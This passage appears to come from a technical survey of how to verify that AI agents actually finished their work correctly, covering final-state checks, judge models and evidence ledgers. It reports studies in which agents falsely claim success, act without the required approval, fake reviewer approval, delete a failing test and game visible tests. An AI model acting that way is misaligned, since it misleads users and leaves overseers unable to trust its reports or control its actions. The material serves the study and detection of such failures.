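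A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message send to after the retirement. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that the checker couldn't detect the change from a mismatch. The checker rejected all 44.

These results show that the program follows its rules in situations its designers thought of. They are little evidence of how it would behave in deployment, because every service was a local simulation and no request went to a real MCP server, A2A agent or message queue. The same two people designed the method, the cases and the checker, so a mistaken assumption could affect all three. The general guarantee comes from a proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete, that every effect passes through a barrier and that the services' reports are true.

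Those assumptions are hard to meet. MCP and A2A don't supply the barriers or the signed accounts, so an engineer would have to obtain them from each service. If a service provides neither an adequate record of its work nor a way to block that work, the verdict stays "indeterminate". If the engineer leaves a service off the list by mistake, the verifier may issue an incorrect certificate.

The certificate also covers only the retired authority. Work under a different root may continue, and effects that a service accepted before its barrier remain unless someone authorizes compensating actions. The certificate does not cover the quality of the work.

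## Checking that the finished work is correct

A system can establish that every agent and outside job has stopped and still have the wrong result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and tells the traveler it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. A termination detector would correctly report that the work has ended.

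An agent can also accurately report work that it should not have done. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveler who wanted to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveler it was done. Comparing the agent's report with its actions would reveal the empty booking field but not the missing approval.

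### Four kinds of check

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A program runs the delivered code or recalculates a result | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Final state | A program compares the stored records with the expected ones | Broken rules along the way, or a false message to the user |
| Claims matched to actions | A program or model looks for the recorded action behind each claim | Mistakes in work that the agent did carry out |
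| Independent review | Another agent or a person examines the result | Errors that the reviewer shares with the worker |

Most tasks need several methods of checking. *Interlock* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, classifies 99,219 completion criteria by method. About 44% require inspecting the delivered content, 41% recalculating a result, 11% comparing the final state with the initial one, and 4% matching text.

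A final-state check can be simple. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and declared the task done after filling in eight. An auditor reread the required cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled.

When a program and a model both check the same work, the designer has to decide which result counts. In *MUSE* (2026), a system that builds three-dimensional scenes, the program's result takes precedence wherever a requirement has an exact test, and a model judges only the rest. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) accepts a model's answer of "supported" only if the model cites evidence in the record and the program's checks pass. An invalid answer from the model counts as "unknown".

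*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies a similar rule to a whole run. The run can end as "done" only if a ledger contains a passing receipt for every part of the task, and what workers write about their progress doesn't affect the verdict. Somebody else can later confirm from the saved files that every receipt exists, but a poor check can still produce a passing receipt for incorrect work.

### ThinkingBox

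In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested final-state checking on a large scale with ThinkingBox, Microsoft's software for running agents in simulated businesses. The 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, and a simulated user supplies missing details when the agent asks.

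After the conversation, a program compares the records with the one correct final state. The agent can take any route to that state, but a missing, wrong or extra change fails the attempt. If $c_i$ is 1 when check $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the verdict is

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m,$$

so a single failed check makes the whole attempt a failure.

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. The table gives four of them.

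| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) |

Kimi-K3 solved almost every task at least once but solved only 68 of them every time. A successful trial run is therefore a poor reason to stop checking later runs of the same task.

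The researchers also asked how many failures would have passed a weaker check. They took 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and looked for outward signs of completion:

- 84.9% ended with a final message that contained the required completion marker and no question.
- 80.9% did so after at least one tool call that changes records.
- 67.2% met both conditions, and the last tool response showed no error.

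A runtime that accepted all these signs together would have passed two-thirds of the failures. In the database comparison, 78% of the failed attempts had wrong values, 43% had unintended extra changes and 25% had missing changes. Some attempts had more than one of these errors.

In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. In the other 30, a model also checks a narrow point, such as whether the reply says that a room preference depends on availability. The benchmark also leaves out work with several reasonable outcomes, because each task has one correct final state.

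A final-state check can also run too early. In the company systems of *World of Workflows* (2026), a change to one record can trigger automatic workflows that alter other tables and undo the finished task, while the agent still treats the task as complete. The runtime should therefore wait for triggered workflows to end before it runs the final check, and it can use termination detection to determine when they have ended.

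### How often agents falsely report success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs in which an agent claims success although the state of its environment shows failure. The first of two datasets contains 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight model families on τ²-bench, which Wang and colleagues used to test progress reports. The benchmark's own program had marked 1,730 of these conversations as failures.

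To find the false successes among these failures, Advani searched each closing message for phrases used to claim completion ("successfully", "has been") and phrases used to admit failure or hand the case over ("unable to process", "shall I proceed"). Messages with only the first kind counted as false successes, those with only the second as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous. A human check of 200 messages matched the labels in 91.5% of cases.

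| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. Since most conversations succeeded, the 616 false successes make up about 6% of all conversations. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

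In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can also act on the environment and check its state. This may discourage false claims, but the low rate doesn't prove that it does. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani could label the runs without interpreting the agents' language. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which never recorded "fail", and any runs that recorded no status.

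That left 1,879 failed runs, of which 1,425 (75.8%) had recorded success. The two remaining designs recorded success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The underlying models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far weaker than current ones, so the rate is weak evidence about today's agents.

More recent agents still claim success when they fail. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex did so in 70.9%. Claude Code claimed success in 94.6% of all its episodes, and 26% of those claims were false.

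### Model judges and simple classifiers

A common way to catch false success is to have another model read the record and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani compared such judges with simple classifiers by a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose that a detector gives every run a suspicion score. If $s_F$ is the score of a randomly chosen false success and $s_T$ that of a randomly chosen true success, then

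$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_F = s_T).$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.65 means the detector ranks such a pair correctly about 65% of the time.

Advani tried five judge models on τ²-bench with five kinds of prompt, and some also with the full task specification. None scored above 0.65, while a classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

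The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Three of them gave runs with completion phrases noticeably higher ratings for completion, whatever the outcome. All five are older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current model might exceed their maximum of 0.65.

The AppWorld comparison, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge, is much less informative because every run in it had failed. The classifier learned to separate agents that reported success from agents that admitted failure, while the judges had to say whether the task was complete. No task was complete, so a perfect judge would have given both groups the same score and received an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.95 also doesn't show that the classifier can tell false success from true success.

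Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures aren't comparable, because the accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs.

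The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, but half the runs in its top 10% were false alarms. It also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. It can help a person decide which runs to examine first, but it doesn't check the booking itself.

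### Judging progress from outside the loop

Long-running agents often work in cycles, and after each cycle somebody has to decide whether the change was an improvement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase signups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated the signups from features such as page size and the number of form steps. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, testing each in three runs of six cycles. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

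| Basis for keeping a change | Changes kept per run | Kept changes that didn't help | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's signup count | 2.7 | 0% by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. In one run that relied on its claims, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer quotation and extra text above the signup button, lowered them to 91, but the agent called each one an improvement.

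The stronger model rejected many bad changes but also 38% of the good ones. It could calculate the size of a page, but the files didn't show how much page size affected signups.

In a second task, the work had to meet five requirements that anybody could check in the files, such as a length of 40 to 80 words. The same model accepted no useless changes in this task. When the loop relied on the agent's own claims instead, half of the accepted changes were still useless. The model's errors in the first task therefore came more from the evidence available to it than from its ability to judge.

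This was a small pilot with one agent model, and its design made the first task nearly impossible to judge from the files. The external measure was also flawed. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted more signups and accepted the change. The judge objected, arguably correctly, that the change would only add unverified users. An external measure protects against false claims, but it may still measure the wrong thing.

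### Tracing claims to evidence

An agent can also give a correct answer without having verified it. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied search agents on questions with several conditions, such as finding a singer who meets three requirements. They call it illusory completion when an agent treats a question as solved while some condition remains unverified or contradicted.

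To detect it, a separate model keeps a ledger with two entries for each candidate answer and condition: whether the search results satisfy it, refute it or leave it unknown, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. If $E(a, C_i)$ is the evidence that answer $a$ meets condition $C_i$, the answer is underverified when

$$E(a, C_i) \ne \text{satisfied} \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

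The two entries help distinguish four patterns. An agent may assert that a condition holds without evidence, overlook evidence against it, keep searching without learning anything new, or stop without addressing it. When Ko and colleagues gave agents a running version of the ledger during the search, underverified answers fell by up to 26.5% and accuracy rose by up to 11.6%.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to general agent work, for a human reviewer. Its software builds a three-layer graph. The bottom layer contains the captured messages, tool calls and results. A model groups these into units of evidence, such as a file or a command with its output, and groups those units into phases of work. Labeled arrows show which items use, produce, check or support others, so the reviewer can trace a claim back to the original records.

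In one LEDGER case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for graphs. After its first tests passed, the agent checked how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, but LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behavior. Only the graph's bottom layer is a direct record, and the model may group or connect the evidence wrongly. Kim and colleagues present two case studies and don't report LEDGER's accuracy, so it is best treated as a guide to the records. Unlike the graph-based termination checks for agent teams, it doesn't test whether work is still outstanding.

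Well-organized evidence can also lead to a wrong answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) scores search agents by how their evidence connects to the answer. Over 1,350 runs, the score predicted correctness with 77.6% accuracy, versus 73.8% for GPT-5.2 reading the full log. Among 100 runs where the score and correctness disagreed, 68 had a high score and a wrong answer. In one of these, the agent settled on the singer Bruno Mars without evidence and kept gathering details about him despite facts that contradicted the question.

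### What makes a judge independent

To be independent, a judge that runs as a separate agent also needs direct access to the files, records or measurements, and a fresh context so that the worker's account doesn't influence it. If it reads only the worker's summary, it has the same gaps as the coordinator in the file review.

The judge should also decide what to check before it looks at the results, since it might otherwise choose only claims that are easy to confirm. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts the claims first, ties each claimed action to a recorded tool call, and then runs checks in a copy of the delivered workspace.

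The runtime must receive the verdict directly from the judge. In the real coding sessions that Zhang examined, some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work.

Recent results support using a separate judge when it has the evidence. On 23 robot tasks in *RUIBench*, a fresh judge detected 70.2% of Claude Code's failures from the final camera images. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its completion claims without rechecking, so a second look could have caught many of the failures. Automatically retrying failed actions lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 75%, but it didn't improve task success. Park and Choi also cite EvilGenie, a study of coding tasks in which model judges detected cheating very effectively and hidden tests added little.

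Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of wrong results. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of wrong results get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second judge adds nothing. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Park and Choi also review earlier research, which found that models better at recognizing their own writing tend to favor it more.

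Models from different companies can share errors too. In a check of ThinkingBox's simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 looked for statements that the users had no basis for. Two people later reviewed 60 of the flagged statements, and one confirmed only 32 while the other confirmed only 30. The two models had initially agreed on 89% of all flagged statements, so they probably shared many of these false alarms. Both reviewers agreed with the models on all 60 sampled statements that the models had cleared.

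### Where tests run out

A passing test shows only that the work meets the requirements the test covers. *VERAS* (2026), a system for planning problems such as scheduling, has each check record which requirements it examined. A separate agent with a fresh context then looks for a counterexample to each remaining requirement. If it finds none, the work may still violate that requirement, but the record shows that no exact check covered it.

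Agents can also learn to pass only the visible tests. SpecBench, another study that Park and Choi review, measured the gap between coding agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests and found that it grows steeply with task length. Keeping some tests hidden makes this behavior easier to detect.

An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a procedural violation, such as skipping a required policy check. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) therefore scores the agent's steps as well as the final state. For example, if a travel agent may never hold two tickets for the same leg, buying a second one counts as a violation even if the agent cancels it later.

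Tests offer little protection if the worker can change them. In Zhang's sessions, an agent that could edit the test folder deleted a failing test. The runtime should keep the tests and expected results where workers can't write to them, and run the final check itself. Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks. Before each run, they confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret text from the simulator's side.

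For many tasks, no program can decide whether the result is right. If the file review produces twelve bug reports, a program can confirm that each one refers to a real line of code, and tests may reproduce nine of the bugs. A person can examine the other three, or the runtime can label them "unverified" in the report to the user. Neither the tests nor a second reviewer can rule out further bugs in the 40 files, so the report can list the files the agents read and the checks the runtime ran, and mark the absence of other bugs as unverified.
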